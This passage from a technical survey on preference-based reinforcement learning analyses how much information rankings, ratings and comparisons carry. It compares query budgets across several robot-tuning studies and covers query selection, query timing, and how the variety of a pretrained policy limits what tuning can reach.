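Most of these calls are also redundant if the ranker is consistent. The algorithm has already compared every pair of runs in the queue, so it could work out their full order. A new run then has only 101 possible places in that order, so its 100 comparisons provide at most log₂ 101, or 6.7, bits. A binary search like LiRE's would find the right place in seven comparisons and reduce the total from a million to about 70,000.

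However, this shortcut works only if the runs can be ranked in a consistent order. SPO is also meant for cyclic preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which can occur when several people's answers are pooled. A new run then has no definite rank among those in the queue, so the other 93 comparisons may well be informative.

### One rating against one comparison

Equal numbers of answers can hide differences in both directions. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) fits a reward model to ratings. The ranker watches one run at a time and puts it in a class such as "bad", "neutral" or "good". The method, R4, draws one run from each class, ranks the runs by the reward model's predicted returns, and penalises the squared difference between each run's predicted rank and its class.

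Kharyal and colleagues compared R4 with three methods that learn from pairwise comparisons and with an older rating method, RbRL. Every method got the same number of answers from a program. R4 achieved significantly higher final returns than all the others on four of six simulated robot tasks. Kharyal and colleagues point out that a comparison shows two trajectories and a rating only one, so for the same number of queries, a person would have to watch twice as many trajectories with the comparison methods as with R4.

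Measured in bits, R4 had the larger budget. In the walking task, the program sorted segments by their true returns into 16 classes at first and 10 later. Each rating could therefore carry 4 bits at first and 3.3 bits later, against 1 bit for a plain comparison. For the same number of queries, comparisons involve viewing twice as many trajectories, but ratings can carry three to four times as many bits. More bits per answer don't guarantee a better policy. RbRL beat the comparison methods on both tasks with a four-legged robot, but lost to all of them on two other tasks.

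A person's ratings may carry less information. Kharyal and colleagues also ran a study with eight participants, who chose their own scales and used between 4 and 12 classes. Each rating can therefore carry at most 2 bits with 4 classes and 3.6 bits with 12. Some participants put only one clip in certain classes, which lowers the information further.

This study's query budget also depends on which ratings are counted. Kharyal and colleagues trained the reward models on 100 ratings per person and task, drawn at random from ratings of 159 clips of a reaching arm or 115 of a hopping robot. Participants could also rate as many practice clips as they liked. Someone who planned a similar session with the arm around 100 ratings would underestimate the work by more than a third.

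### Twenty rankings or two hundred

Even the number of oracle calls in Hu and colleagues' prompt tuning is uncertain by a factor of ten. Their settings allow up to 20 iterations, with 10 steps per iteration when tuning online, and each query ranks all 15 noisy prompts. With one run per prompt, tuning for one task takes up to 200 rankings and 3,000 episodes if every step is a query, or up to 20 rankings and 300 episodes if every iteration is a query.

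The evidence is mixed on whether each step or each iteration uses one ranking. Hu and colleagues also list 10 steps per iteration for pretraining, where a step is presumably one update of the weights. In the offline version of prompt tuning, an iteration has eight steps with batches of 32, for a total of 256, the size of their small datasets. Both details suggest that a step is one update, and therefore one ranking. However, the published algorithm has a single loop over "iterations" with one ranking in each. Hu and colleagues also say that they gave the online version about as many new trajectories as the other versions had stored samples. In the D4RL tests, there were fewer than 256 stored samples, which fits 300 episodes much better than 3,000. The paper doesn't link to code that would settle the matter.

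The number of episodes could be higher on either reading, because the online formula scores a prompt by its expected return, and Hu and colleagues don't state how many runs they used to estimate it. Five runs per prompt would make 1,500 or 15,000 episodes. The offline version uses 20 or 160 rankings without running the policy.

Hu and colleagues offer their learning curves as a first guide to how many queries a person would have to answer, so the factor of ten matters in practice. If sorting 15 runs takes 41 comparisons and a person makes 900 comparisons an hour, 20 rankings take about an hour and 200 take about nine. Real robot runs would take longer to compare, because the rate of 900 an hour comes from clips of one or two seconds.

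The uncertainty also affects how to read the later comparison by Rietz and colleagues, in which ZO-RankSGD did badly with 250 runs per task. If Hu and colleagues used 300 episodes, the comparison was close to the original conditions. If they used 3,000, the method got less than a tenth of the runs it was designed for, and its poor result is weaker evidence against it.

### Costs outside the budget

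Labelling PrefPI's runs as successes or failures also requires answers, which a budget leaves out if it counts only the choice of the best 16 runs. If 90% of 40 runs succeed, the labels carry up to 19 bits, about half as much information as that choice.

Choosing the size of an update can also take queries. Tang and colleagues' line search doubles the number of oracle calls. Trying five fixed step sizes with 200 rankings each uses 1,000 rankings, even if only the best attempt appears in the results. Swamy and colleagues' formula counts only the calls in one training run, which leaves out their extensive search for good reward-model settings and the validation data they use to pick the best policy from that run. These extra queries take no human effort when a program does the ranking, but a person would have to answer them too.

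Checking whether the policy has improved can take as many runs as the tuning itself. Bozkurt, Xu and colleagues (2026) counted both against one interaction budget in *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets*, though they used the simulator's rewards, not preferences. They pretrained 16 policies for each set of recordings of a simulated walking robot. Their algorithm then tuned one policy for 10,000 environment steps, spent another 10,000 measuring its return, forecast how much further it might improve, and either continued with it or switched to another.

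| Use of the environment steps | 160,000 steps | 320,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| All on tuning one policy, chosen from the recordings | 36.7 | 55.0 |
| All on measuring the 16 policies, with no tuning | 78.5 | 75.1 |
| Half on tuning and half on measuring, with switching | 85.0 | 82.6 |

A score of 100 represents the best policy achievable with the available steps. Two of the scores fall when the steps are doubled because the best achievable policy improves.

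Much of the difference comes from the choice of policy. The policy that looked best from the recordings scored only 31.0 before tuning in the smaller test, so an engineer with a single pretrained policy has less to gain from measuring. But tuning can also make a policy worse, and without measurements nobody would know. On one set of walking recordings, it lowered the chosen policy's score from 22.7 to 6.1.

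Preference tuning has no reward to measure, so the ranker must also spend time checking each updated policy. Hu and colleagues used 50 evaluation episodes per task. If they repeated this after each of the 20 iterations, the checks took 1,000 episodes, more than three times the 300 that tuning needs on the lower reading. Tang and colleagues' line search needs no separate check because its candidates include the current policy.

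The data collected before the first query may be the largest item to count. Hu and colleagues' ant policy was trained on recordings of running in 45 other directions, with rewards, before it was trained on any rankings. The clips in Kharyal and colleagues' study came from agents in training, which provided a useful range from very poor to competent behaviour. A robot's owner without such recordings would have to produce them.

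### One ledger for four studies

The table covers one experiment from each study. For Hu and colleagues, that is online tuning on one task, with one run per prompt. For Swamy and colleagues, the table includes only the tests in which the program chose the higher true return. For Kharyal and colleagues, it covers one participant rating clips of the reaching arm, and the pairs and bits are for the 100 ratings used. For Choi and colleagues, it covers LiRE with 500 answers. Trajectories are distinct runs or segments, and the bit counts are upper bounds.

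| | Hu and colleagues | Swamy and colleagues | Kharyal and colleagues | Choi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranker | program | program | person | program |
| Oracle calls | 20 or 200 rankings of 15 | 1 million comparisons | 159 ratings, of which 100 used | 500 comparisons |
| Trajectories viewed | 300 or 3,000 | about 10,000 | 159, plus practice clips | about 237 |
| Implied pairs | 2,100 or 21,000 | 1 million | at most about 4,600 | about 5,700 |
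| Bits | 805 or 8,050 | about 67,000 | 200 to 360, depending on the scale | 792 |
| Human minutes | none | none | about 60 for the whole session | none |
| New environment steps during tuning | not reported | about 10 million | not reported | none |
| Answers spent on choosing settings | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Earlier data | recordings with rewards from related tasks | none | 1,000 episodes of an agent in training | recordings of agents in training |

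## What a budget of a given size can teach

In Hu and colleagues' prompt tuning, 20 rankings carry at most 805 bits, or about 4.5 bits for each of the 180 numbers in the ant's prompt. That is enough to choose each number from 22 possible values. If the same rankings had to set all 600,000 weights of the network, each weight would get about a thousandth of a bit. One experiment on stored data did teach a large policy something with only ten pairwise comparisons, although arithmetic like this seems to rule that out.

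### The counting argument

Suppose that tuning has to set 100 numbers, each to the nearest hundredth of its range. There are then 100¹⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰, possible settings, and picking one of them takes about 664 bits. The argument for a minimum budget has three premises:

- An answer with n possible outcomes carries at most log₂ n bits.
- Every setting is equally likely to be the one the owner wants.
- The tuning program learns about the owner's wishes only from the answers.

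A full ranking of 15 runs carries at most 40.3 bits, so the owner has to give at least 17 rankings, or 665 pairwise comparisons. With 16 rankings there are only about 10¹⁹⁴ possible sequences of answers. Two owners who give the same answers get the same policy, so fewer than one owner in a million could get the right policy.

Real rankers make mistakes, which raises the minimum number of comparisons. If the ranker gets 10% of comparisons wrong at random, each one provides at most 0.53 bits, and the minimum rises from 665 to about 1,250. If it gets 25% wrong, the minimum is about 3,500.

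Practical methods also get much less information from each answer than the maximum possible. On the simplest test function, the sum of the squares of 100 numbers, ZO-RankSGD would need about 77 error-free rankings of 15 candidates to bring the numbers 100 times closer to the optimum, even if it were given the best step size every time. That is more than four times the minimum of 17.

The assumption that every setting is equally likely is much weaker, and it errs in the other direction, by overstating how many queries are needed. If only five of the 100 numbers have to change, setting them takes 33 bits. If the program doesn't know which five, identifying them among about 75 million possible combinations adds 26 bits. Two rankings of 15 could then be enough in principle. Some behaviour is even simpler to specify. If an owner wants the bowl carried at some height between 10 and 50 centimetres,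 to the nearest centimetre, there are about 40 options. Six comparisons can find the right one, provided that the program already knows how to change the height.

The query budget limits how many different preferences tuning can distinguish, but not how many weights it can change. Ten pairwise comparisons have 1,024 possible sequences of answers, so for a given random seed, tuning can produce at most 1,024 different policies. If one of them suits the owner, ten comparisons can be enough, even if the policies differ in a billion weights. Success then depends on whether the pretrained policy, the stored data and the tuning method make those policies sensible.

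### Comparisons near a tie

Random mistakes at a fixed rate are a mild form of noise. A ranker usually makes more mistakes when two runs are nearly equal, and tuning produces more and more such pairs as it approaches the best policy. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, worked out what this costs. In their model, the ranker compares two settings x and y of d parameters and identifies the one with the lower score f with probability at least

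½ + min(δ, μ |f(x) − f(y)|^(κ−1)),

where δ and μ are positive constants. If κ is 1, the ranker is equally reliable however close the scores are. If κ is 2, the ranker's advantage over a coin toss shrinks in proportion to the difference. Adding normally distributed noise to each score before comparing them gives κ = 2, and the Bradley-Terry model behaves the same way near a tie.

After T comparisons, no algorithm can guarantee an expected gap between its final score and the best possible score that is smaller than the order of

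- exp(−cT/d) if κ is 1, for some constant c
- √(d/T) if κ is 2.

Under the exponential bound, each further digit of precision takes a number of comparisons proportional to d, which agrees with the counting argument. With κ = 2, making the gap ten times smaller takes 100 times as many comparisons. Near the optimum, the gap grows with the square of the distance, so setting the parameters ten times more precisely takes 10,000 times as many. By the counting argument, the same improvement in parameter precision requires only 3.3 more bits per parameter.

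Jamieson and colleagues prove this for functions that curve upwards at some minimum rate in every direction and whose slope changes at a limited rate. Including less well-behaved functions cannot make the worst case easier. A particular robot task may still be much easier than the worst case, especially if few of its parameters matter.

Asking for scores instead of comparisons would not help much. If the ranker scored each run with normally distributed noise, the bound would still be of order √(d/T), so the error would fall no faster with more queries. This supports asking people for comparisons, which are easier to give.

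The paper also gives an algorithm that picks one parameter at random, uses comparisons to find an interval containing that parameter's best value, and repeatedly halves the interval. When the ranker is unreliable, the algorithm repeats each comparison until one answer has a clear majority. If the ranker is right 75% of the time, at most about 57 repetitions settle a comparison with 95% confidence. If it is right 51% of the time, a comparison can take about 120,000 repetitions. The algorithm limits the number of repetitions by testing several equally spaced values. This works because, on a curve with a single minimum, two neighbouring values can tie only if a third is clearly different.

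Its guarantee is d times worse than the lower bound when κ is 2. With 100 parameters, that gap could mean up to 10,000 times as many comparisons, and nobody knew at the time which bound was closer to the truth. Repeating a query is also harder with people than in the theory. Someone who sees the same two videos again will probably give the same answer, so getting an independent answer requires another person or new runs of the robot.

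### What longer rankings add

Picking the best of 100 runs can provide 6.6 bits of information, while a pairwise comparison can provide one. But this advantage can disappear under the Plackett-Luce model. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* studies how to find a nearly best option among n.

That 2018 paper proves that the number of answers needed is of the same order whether the ranker picks a winner from two options or from all of them. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) reaches the same conclusion for ranking all n options. If the options are nearly equal, the winner is almost random, so most of the 6.6 bits describe the ranker's noise. Answers that rank the best few options, instead of naming only the winner, do reduce the number of queries.

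*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) nevertheless recommends picking the best run from larger sets when labels are scarce and from smaller sets when they are plentiful. This recommendation assumes that each choice uses one label, however many options the ranker looks at. The paper also underestimates the work of choosing, which it puts at log₂ N comparisons in a knockout tournament. That is the number of rounds, and a tournament among 16 runs takes 15 comparisons over its four rounds.

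Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022, *Human-in-the-loop*) analysed an agent that runs n policies in every round and receives a separate preference for each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs. They assume that some policy wins at least half of its comparisons with each other policy, and that the true preferences belong to a known family of functions. Their bound on the agent's total shortfall has one part for learning how the environment works and another for learning the preferences. For the same number of runs, comparing all n policies with each other shrinks the preference part by a factor of √n and leaves the other part unchanged.

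With n = 15, the preference part becomes 3.9 times smaller. But the owner gives 14 times as many answers as they would if the same runs were split into separate pairs, and averaging 14 times as many independent answers would already reduce the error by a factor of about √14, or 3.7. The gain is therefore per robot run, with hardly any per answer. A real ranking is also less informative than in this model, because its pairs are not independent. Chen, Zhong and colleagues left true rankings as an open problem.

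Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, addressed it for single choices, such as which of several actions to take in a given situation. They assume that rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model and that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, so learning the preferences means learning d weights. If every one of T rankings contains K options, the final policy falls short of the best one by at most the order of

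d / √(KT),

leaving out logarithmic factors. Earlier bounds had grown with the square or cube of K, as if longer rankings did harm, although this came from the proofs and not from the rankings.

KT is the total number of options shown. By this bound, 100 rankings of 15 are exactly as good as 750 pairwise comparisons, since both show 1,500 options. Longer rankings therefore save queries but not viewing time. They may even take more effort, because someone who sorts by comparing pairs might need 4,100 or more judgements to produce those 100 rankings. Rankings could still be worth more than this bound implies. Under the corresponding lower bound, d/(K√T), 100 rankings of 15 could be worth as many as 5,600 comparisons.

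The extra options also have to be well chosen. The algorithm of Lee and colleagues starts with the pair whose comparison is most uncertain and adds another option only if doing so does not lower the set's average uncertainty. If the owner's robot had produced three interesting runs and twelve near-copies, the algorithm would stop adding options well before it reached 15.

Experiments with groups of runs support the same conclusion. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tested groupwise comparisons of behaviours against pairwise comparisons in six environments. When an algorithm chose the groups, the final policies earned higher average rewards than those trained with pairwise comparisons in four environments. When users could also explore the behaviours and form their own comparisons, the average was higher in all six. The paper attributes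 the benefit to judging more pairs at once or finding more informative ones.

### Where the curves flatten

Christiano and colleagues (2017) started from policies with random weights, so their 700 scripted answers had to define the whole task, including what counts as walking. Results with much smaller budgets come from easier starting points.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, used ten pairwise comparisons per task. Their method works offline, on stored runs of a simulated robot arm. They recorded 1,000 trajectories per task, 50 from a noisy version of a scripted expert and 950 from the same policy with a random action substituted 80% of the time. A program with access to the true reward compared 50-step segments. The method fitted a reward model to these comparisons, used it to label all the stored data, and trained a policy on the labelled data.

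The policy had to learn from the answers which stored behaviour to imitate. This is a much smaller problem than defining a task from nothing, and it fits the counting argument, since ten bits can do much to separate competent segments from mostly random ones.

The table shows how the scores changed with the budget, on a scale where an expert scores about 100. For comparison, it includes behavioural cloning of all the data and a policy trained with every reward set to zero.

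| Task | Cloning | Zero reward | 10 queries | 20 queries | 30 queries | 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | 13.2 | 38.1 | 50.3 | 75.9 | 79.1 | 79.9 |
| Coffee-push | 2.5 | 7.6 | 56.7 | 55.3 | 58.9 | 59.5 |
| Disassemble | 9.3 | 9.3 | 26.6 | 30.6 | 35.7 | 38.3 |
| Push | 1.2 | 57.5 | 50.9 | 76.8 | 82.7 | 84.0 |

Tuning with 30 queries produced between 91% and 99% of the improvement over the cloning score that 100 queries produced. On coffee-push, the score barely changed after ten queries.

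On the push task, however, a policy trained with every reward set to zero scored higher than one trained with ten comparisons, even though it had no information about the goal. (Elsewhere, the paper gives the ten-comparison score as 59.1, which would put it slightly ahead.) The zero-reward policy scored 57.5 and cloning scored 1.2, which is also odd, because with every reward at zero this training algorithm should weight all recorded actions equally, which amounts to cloning. On coffee-push, the ten comparisons clearly mattered, since neither baseline reached 8.

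Yang, Hu and colleagues also prove a bound that helps explain the flattening. With N stored trajectories and K queries, the policy's shortfall is at most a sum of terms that shrink as 1/√N and a term that shrinks as 1/√K. More queries reduce only the last term, so the curve has to level off at a height that depends on the stored data. The actual curves level off faster than the 1/√K term predicts. If gains followed that term, going from 30 to 100 queries would add about 60% as much as going from 10 to 30. On the push task, the gain was 31.8 points from 10 to 30 queries and only 1.3 points from 30 to 100. After 30 queries, something other than a shortage of answers was probably limiting the policy.

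Ten queries have not been shown to be enough for people.

In the test with human rankers, 15 people each made 50 comparisons for each of five Atari games, giving 750 answers per game. OPRIDE scored higher than four other offline methods in every game, but the test did not vary the budget.

*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) tested online tuning with different numbers of queries on simulated robot-arm tasks. A program answered the queries, and the policies started from random weights. More queries generally led to higher success rates. Unlike a fixed set of recordings, the runs kept changing as the policy improved, so later answers could be about behaviour that did not exist when earlier ones were given.

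### Choosing what to ask

A common way to learn more from the same number of queries is to ask about pairs of runs for which several reward models' predictions differ. The program trains perhaps three reward models from different random starting weights, and each predicts the probability that the owner will prefer run A to run B. If the predictions are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the owner's answer will correct at least one model substantially. If they are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, the answer will probably change the models little.

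The queries on which the reward models disagree most are the ones that improve the reward model most, but answering them may not improve the policy. Suppose the reward models disagree about whether it is worse to drop the bowl to the left of the table or to the right. An answer would make the reward model more accurate, but a policy that never drops the bowl would behave as before.

*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this problem on a small example. An agent had to cross a 10 × 10 square to a goal, moving at most one unit along each axis per step. The researchers trained it with PEBBLE, a method that fits a reward model to comparisons and keeps all of the agent's past experience for reuse. Whether PEBBLE chose segments to compare at random or by disagreement, most came from places that the current policy no longer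 visited. When the researchers restricted the choice to recent segments, the agent learned faster.

The full method, QPA, draws its queries at random from the ten most recent trajectories, takes half of its training data from those trajectories, and cuts each labelled segment into many shorter ones. PEBBLE and a more elaborate successor both chose queries by disagreement. With the same number of answers from a scripted oracle, QPA clearly outperformed both on all six simulated walking and running tasks.

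QPA changes three things at once, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of query choice. Two other tests support the explanation better. Changing PEBBLE only to use recent queries improved its results, and drawing 20% or 50% of QPA's queries from the whole history reduced its performance. Methods that rank only fresh runs of the current policy, such as PrefPI, avoid the problem automatically.

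OPRIDE cannot collect new runs, so it looks for pairs of stored runs whose comparison would affect the choice of policy. It trains two value networks, which estimate total future reward and not just the reward at each step. Suppose the networks value run A at 8 and 2, and run B at 3 and 7. The first rates A higher by 5 and the second rates B higher by 5, so either answer contradicts one of them. If they valued run C at 9 and 3, they would disagree about C as much as about A, but both would rate C one point above A, so comparing A with C would not show which network is more accurate. OPRIDE picks the pair for which the two networks' margins differ most, gets the answer, retrains the networks and picks again.

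The table compares three ways of choosing ten queries, with the rest of the method unchanged.

| Task | Random | Reward disagreement | Value difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin picking | 71.9 | 78.5 | 93.3 |
| Button press over a wall | 77.2 | 67.4 | 77.7 |
| Door closing | 72.3 | 88.3 | 94.8 |
| Faucet closing | 59.4 | 48.7 | 73.1 |
| Peg insertion | 13.8 | 9.7 | 79.0 |
| Reaching | 83.3 | 86.6 | 88.0 |
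| Sweeping | 28.7 | 18.2 | 78.5 |

Random queries beat queries chosen by disagreement on four of the seven tasks and did about as well on average, with 58 points against 57. On the button task, they also matched queries chosen by value difference. Choosing by value difference did far better on peg insertion and sweeping, where the other two approaches mostly failed. It requires retraining networks after every answer, which takes computer time but not the owner's time. A full run took little more than an hour on one graphics card.

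An owner without such a system loses little by choosing runs at random, as long as they come from the current policy. Choosing them by disagreement between reward models is harder to justify on this evidence, because it adds complexity without a reliable gain.

### Spending the budget early or late

A policy with random weights produces few runs worth ranking at first, so Katkuri and colleagues let their agent explore a variety of states before the first query. A pretrained policy can already produce competent runs, so the owner can start ranking immediately, but using the whole budget on the first batch is still risky.

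On two tasks with a four-legged robot, QPA at first learned faster than an agent trained on the true reward, then stalled after the scripted oracle stopped answering queries. The reward model had learned from behaviour that the policy no longer produced. When Hu, Li and colleagues increased the budget and spread the answers over the whole of training, QPA often learned faster than the agent with the true reward, and on one task it finished with a higher score. They changed the budget's size and timing together, so the test cannot separate the two effects.

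Cho and colleagues also spread their queries throughout training, whereas methods with a reward model tend to use most of theirs early. With the same number of queries per task, their method performed about as well as PEBBLE, although only PEBBLE had an unsupervised pretraining phase. The two methods differ in too many other ways for this result to establish which query timing is better.

Late queries yield less information because the runs become more alike as the policy improves. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a comparison between runs whose utilities differ by 1 carries about 0.16 bits. If the difference is 0.1, it carries about 0.002 bits, roughly a ninetieth as much. Cho and colleagues compare segments from the newest policy with segments from one of the previous 25, which should keep the differences larger than between two runs of the newest policy. An owner tuning the bowl policy could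 do the same by saving a few recordings from earlier rounds and including them in later rankings.

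## What pretraining contributes and what it rules out

An owner tuning the bowl policy doesn't have to use comparisons to teach it how to grip a bowl, because it learned that from the demonstrations. Pretraining saves queries by confining the search to policies that resemble a competent one. But if the behaviour the owner wants lies outside those policies, tuning with rankings may never find it.

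### Searching near the clone

BRIDGE, an algorithm that Macuglia and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, builds the saving into its design. It works in three steps:

1. Clone the demonstrator from n demonstrations, and use the same recordings to estimate how the environment responds to actions.
2. Collect all policies whose behaviour is close enough to the clone's.
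3. Ask for pairwise comparisons, running only policies from this set.

Closeness here means a small Hellinger distance. If two policies produce a trajectory τ with probabilities P(τ) and Q(τ), the squared distance is

H² = 1 − Σ √(P(τ) × Q(τ)),

with the sum taken over all trajectories. It is 0 for policies that behave identically and 1 for policies that never produce the same trajectory. More demonstrations make the clone more accurate, so a smaller set is enough to contain the demonstrator's own policy. Macuglia and colleagues prove that the necessary radius shrinks as 1/√n, up to a logarithmic factor. Four times as many demonstrations therefore halve it.

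For the third step, BRIDGE assumes that the ranker's utility is a weighted sum of known features of a run, such as the bowl's average height and speed, and that answers follow the Bradley-Terry model. It uses the queries to estimate the weights. In each round, BRIDGE picks the two policies whose comparison should reduce its uncertainty most, runs both, and asks the ranker which run was better. It then drops any policy that the answers so far rule out as the best.

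The theorem limits the regret. In one round, this is the expected utility of the best policy minus the average for the two policies that BRIDGE ran. Over T rounds, the total is with high probability at most

Õ( √T × √log(1 + T/n) + √T / √(n × γ) ).

Each round uses one comparison, so T is also the number of comparisons. γ is the probability of the rarest state-action pair that the demonstrator ever produces at a given step. Õ omits logarithmic factors and constants, including the numbers of states and actions. With 100 comparisons, the first term is 8.3 for 100 demonstrations and 1.0 for 10,000. For a fixed number of comparisons, the whole bound goes to zero as n grows.

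This short form is more favourable than the full theorem in the appendix, which includes terms that shrink only with the fourth root of n, so halving them takes 16 times as many demonstrations. The constants are also so large that, for the 4 × 4 grid world in the experiments, at 95% confidence, the formula gives a radius below 1 only after well over a million demonstrations. A radius of 1 excludes nothing, so the experiments must have used much smaller radii than the theorem requires.

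### Four tests with a scripted ranker

Macuglia and colleagues tested BRIDGE on two small decision problems and two simulated robots. The decision problems were StarMDP, which has five states, with two demonstrations, and Gridworld, with ten. The robots were Reacher, a two-jointed arm, with 20 demonstrations, and Ant, which has four legs, with 30. A program that read the true reward made all the comparisons. Averaged over 20 random seeds, BRIDGE had lower total regret in all four tasks than both the clone alone and a method that used only online comparisons.

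The set-up favoured BRIDGE, especially on the robots. The researchers couldn't list every possible neural network, so they built a pool of candidates by adding noise to the clone's weights. Small amounts of noise produced policies about as good as the clone or better, while large amounts produced the mediocre and bad ones. BRIDGE then kept the candidates whose average features were close to the clone's. In such a pool, a policy near the clone is nearly always good, so the filter mostly removed candidates that the researchers had deliberately made worse. The online-only method had to use queries to identify them. Each round on the robots used ten comparisons of the same two policies, so 200 rounds took 2,000 answers.

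In Gridworld, the filter reduced 500,000 random policies to fewer than 50. By the counting argument, that reduction would otherwise take at least 13 error-free comparisons. The online-only method searched a pool of 1,000 policies, so relative to that method the filter saved only four or five comparisons.

On Reacher, a large radius filtered out so few policies that BRIDGE did hardly better than the online-only method. A very small radius excluded the best policies, and no number of queries could then recover them.

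The quality of the demonstrations matters as much as their number. In a separate Gridworld test, Macuglia and colleagues replaced some of the expert's actions with random ones and measured how many candidate policies the filter kept.

| Demonstrations | No random actions | 10% random | 20% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 40 | 58.5% | 80.4% | 95.3% |
| 80 | 28.9% | 66.3% | 92.0% |
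| 1,000 | 8.0% | 65.6% | 95.4% |

With clean data, a hundred times as many demonstrations made the set about twelve times smaller. With 10% random actions, going from 80 demonstrations to 1,000 achieved nothing. (Ten clean demonstrations excluded almost no policies here, although ten were enough to exclude nearly all of them in the main test. The two tests must have used different radii or different candidates.)

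The choice of features strongly affected both BRIDGE and the online-only method. On Reacher, learning was fastest when the features were the distance to the target and the size of the actions, which together almost make up the reward. Learning was slower and ended at a worse policy when the features were plain averages of states and actions, because part of the reward is not a weighted sum of those averages. An owner who cares about the bowl's highest point would have the same problem if the features recorded only its average height.

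### If the demonstrator was not ideal

BRIDGE's theory assumes that the demonstrator already behaves optimally under the preferences that the queries are supposed to reveal, so the person who steered the arm must have wanted the same thing as the person who ranks its runs, and must have achieved it.

Under this assumption, the queries only have to correct the clone's mistakes. In Ant, for example, a clone of an expert quickly comes close to the expert's performance, but it still occasionally flips over, and fixing that by imitation alone takes many more demonstrations. Comparisons can help pick out a version that stays upright.

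Preference queries may add little even in this role. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) restates a known result that a clone's expected shortfall shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, again up to a logarithmic factor. Running the clone for T rounds without queries therefore gives regret of order T/n. Ignoring constants, BRIDGE's bound can be lower than this only if T exceeds n², which is more than 400 comparisons for 20 demonstrations. These are worst-case bounds, and BRIDGE did beat the clone in its tests with shorter sessions. But if the demonstrator is ideal, collecting more demonstrations is a serious alternative to queries.

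Now suppose that every demonstrator carried the bowl at about 15 cm and the owner wants 35 cm. The ideal policy is then outside the set, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply. BRIDGE can still find the best policy inside the set, perhaps one that reaches 17 cm, but each further round adds regret for the gap between 17 cm and 35 cm, so total regret grows in proportion to T. More demonstrations at 15 cm make this worse because they shrink the set around that height.

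This is the usual situation in preference tuning. Macuglia and colleagues also mention earlier theory in which pretraining on non-expert data brought no statistical benefit, although the online phase in that work used rewards. BRIDGE is therefore good evidence that demonstrations can replace queries about what the demonstrator did well, but it provides no evidence about preferences the demonstrator did not share.

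### Effective support

BRIDGE deliberately excludes distant policies, but a pretrained policy imposes a similar limit even without such a rule. Rho and colleagues define the effective support of a policy as the set of trajectories whose probability density is at least a small threshold ε. Although a diffusion policy can in principle produce almost any motion, in practice an owner sees only motions from the effective support.

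Suppose the bowl's maximum height is normally distributed across runs, with a mean of 15 cm and a standard deviation of 1 cm. (Rho and colleagues measured a similar relative spread, 6.8%, in their simulated detour experiments.) About one run in 740 then reaches 18 cm, and one in 3.5 million reaches 20 cm. The highest of 40 runs is usually about 17 cm. An owner who wants 20 cm can rank a 17 cm run above a 16 cm run, but can't favour a 20 cm run because there isn't one among the candidates.

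A reward model might extrapolate from "17 beats 16" to "20 beats 17", or it might assign values near zero to unvisited places, as FDPP's did.

Repeated rounds of tuning can raise the average height in steps. If the owner picks the best 16 of the 40 runs, their average height is about 16 cm. If the tuned policy then centres on 16 cm and still varies by 1 cm, its next 40 runs will include one at about 18 cm. After five such rounds, the average will be close to 20 cm.

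This works only if the policy keeps varying. The 16 selected runs have a standard deviation of only about 0.56 cm, because selection removes the lower part of the distribution. A policy that imitates them exactly has the same smaller spread. If the spread shrinks by the same factor every round, the average stalls at about 17 cm, as high as the best run in the first batch. PrefPI counteracts this with guidance and by keeping successful runs from every round.

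### The same average, with more variety

Rho and colleagues directly tested how much the initial variety matters. They trained two versions of π0.5, each on 100 synthetic demonstrations. The bowl's height averaged 15 cm in both sets, but it ranged evenly from 12.5 to 17.5 cm in one and from 14 to 16 cm in the other. They then ran PrefPI on both versions with three random seeds, using a program to mark the runs with the higher bowl as preferred.

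| Heights in the demonstrations | Height after tuning | Success rate after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5–17.5 cm | about 24 cm | above 85% |
| 14–16 cm | about 20 cm | about 50% |

Both policies ended well above the heights in their demonstrations, so pretraining did not strictly limit them to what they had been shown. The policy pretrained on the narrower set gained less height and failed far more often. Some of the 4 cm difference may come from starting with better demonstrations, since the wider set contained some that were 1.5 cm higher than any in the narrower set.

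Rho and colleagues suggest two reasons for the benefit. A network trained at many heights may still perform well at new ones, and guidance may get a clearer direction when the preferred runs differ more from the rest. The experiment does not separate these explanations. The low success rate fits the first better, since an unclear direction alone would be unlikely to make the policy start failing.

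The initial policy's runs varied even less on LiftDetour, the task where PrefPI's success rate fell to about 30%. Over 250 runs, the detour averaged 1.90 cm with a standard deviation of 0.022 cm. The scripted ranker could sort runs that differed by a fifth of a millimetre, but with a human ranker, PrefPI would probably have had no usable signal in the first round. Hu and colleagues similarly found that a poor starting prompt reduced performance by more than tuning could recover.

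### Pretraining for variety

If variety matters so much, engineers should consider it when they pretrain. Longer training can reduce it. Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026), in *Beyond Validation Loss*, measured this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs from the same starting position succeeds. If a run from position c succeeds with probability q(c), then

pass@k = average over starting positions of 1 − (1 − q(c))ᵏ.

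Suppose an early version of a policy succeeds 40% of the time from each of two positions, and a later version succeeds 90% of the time from the first and never from the second. The average success rate rises from 40% to 45%, but pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 attempts succeeds, falls from nearly 100% to 50%. No ranking of the later version's runs can teach it to succeed from the second position.

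Something similar happened to diffusion policies trained on 200 demonstrations per task. Pass@k for large k peaked early and then declined while average success kept improving, as the networks fitted their particular demonstrations more closely. Sun and colleagues then tuned an earlier version and the final one with filtered imitation, using the same number of runs for each. The two had similar success rates before tuning. Afterwards, the earlier version succeeded more often, by 37% to 32% on a threading task and by 56% to 50% on putting away a mug.

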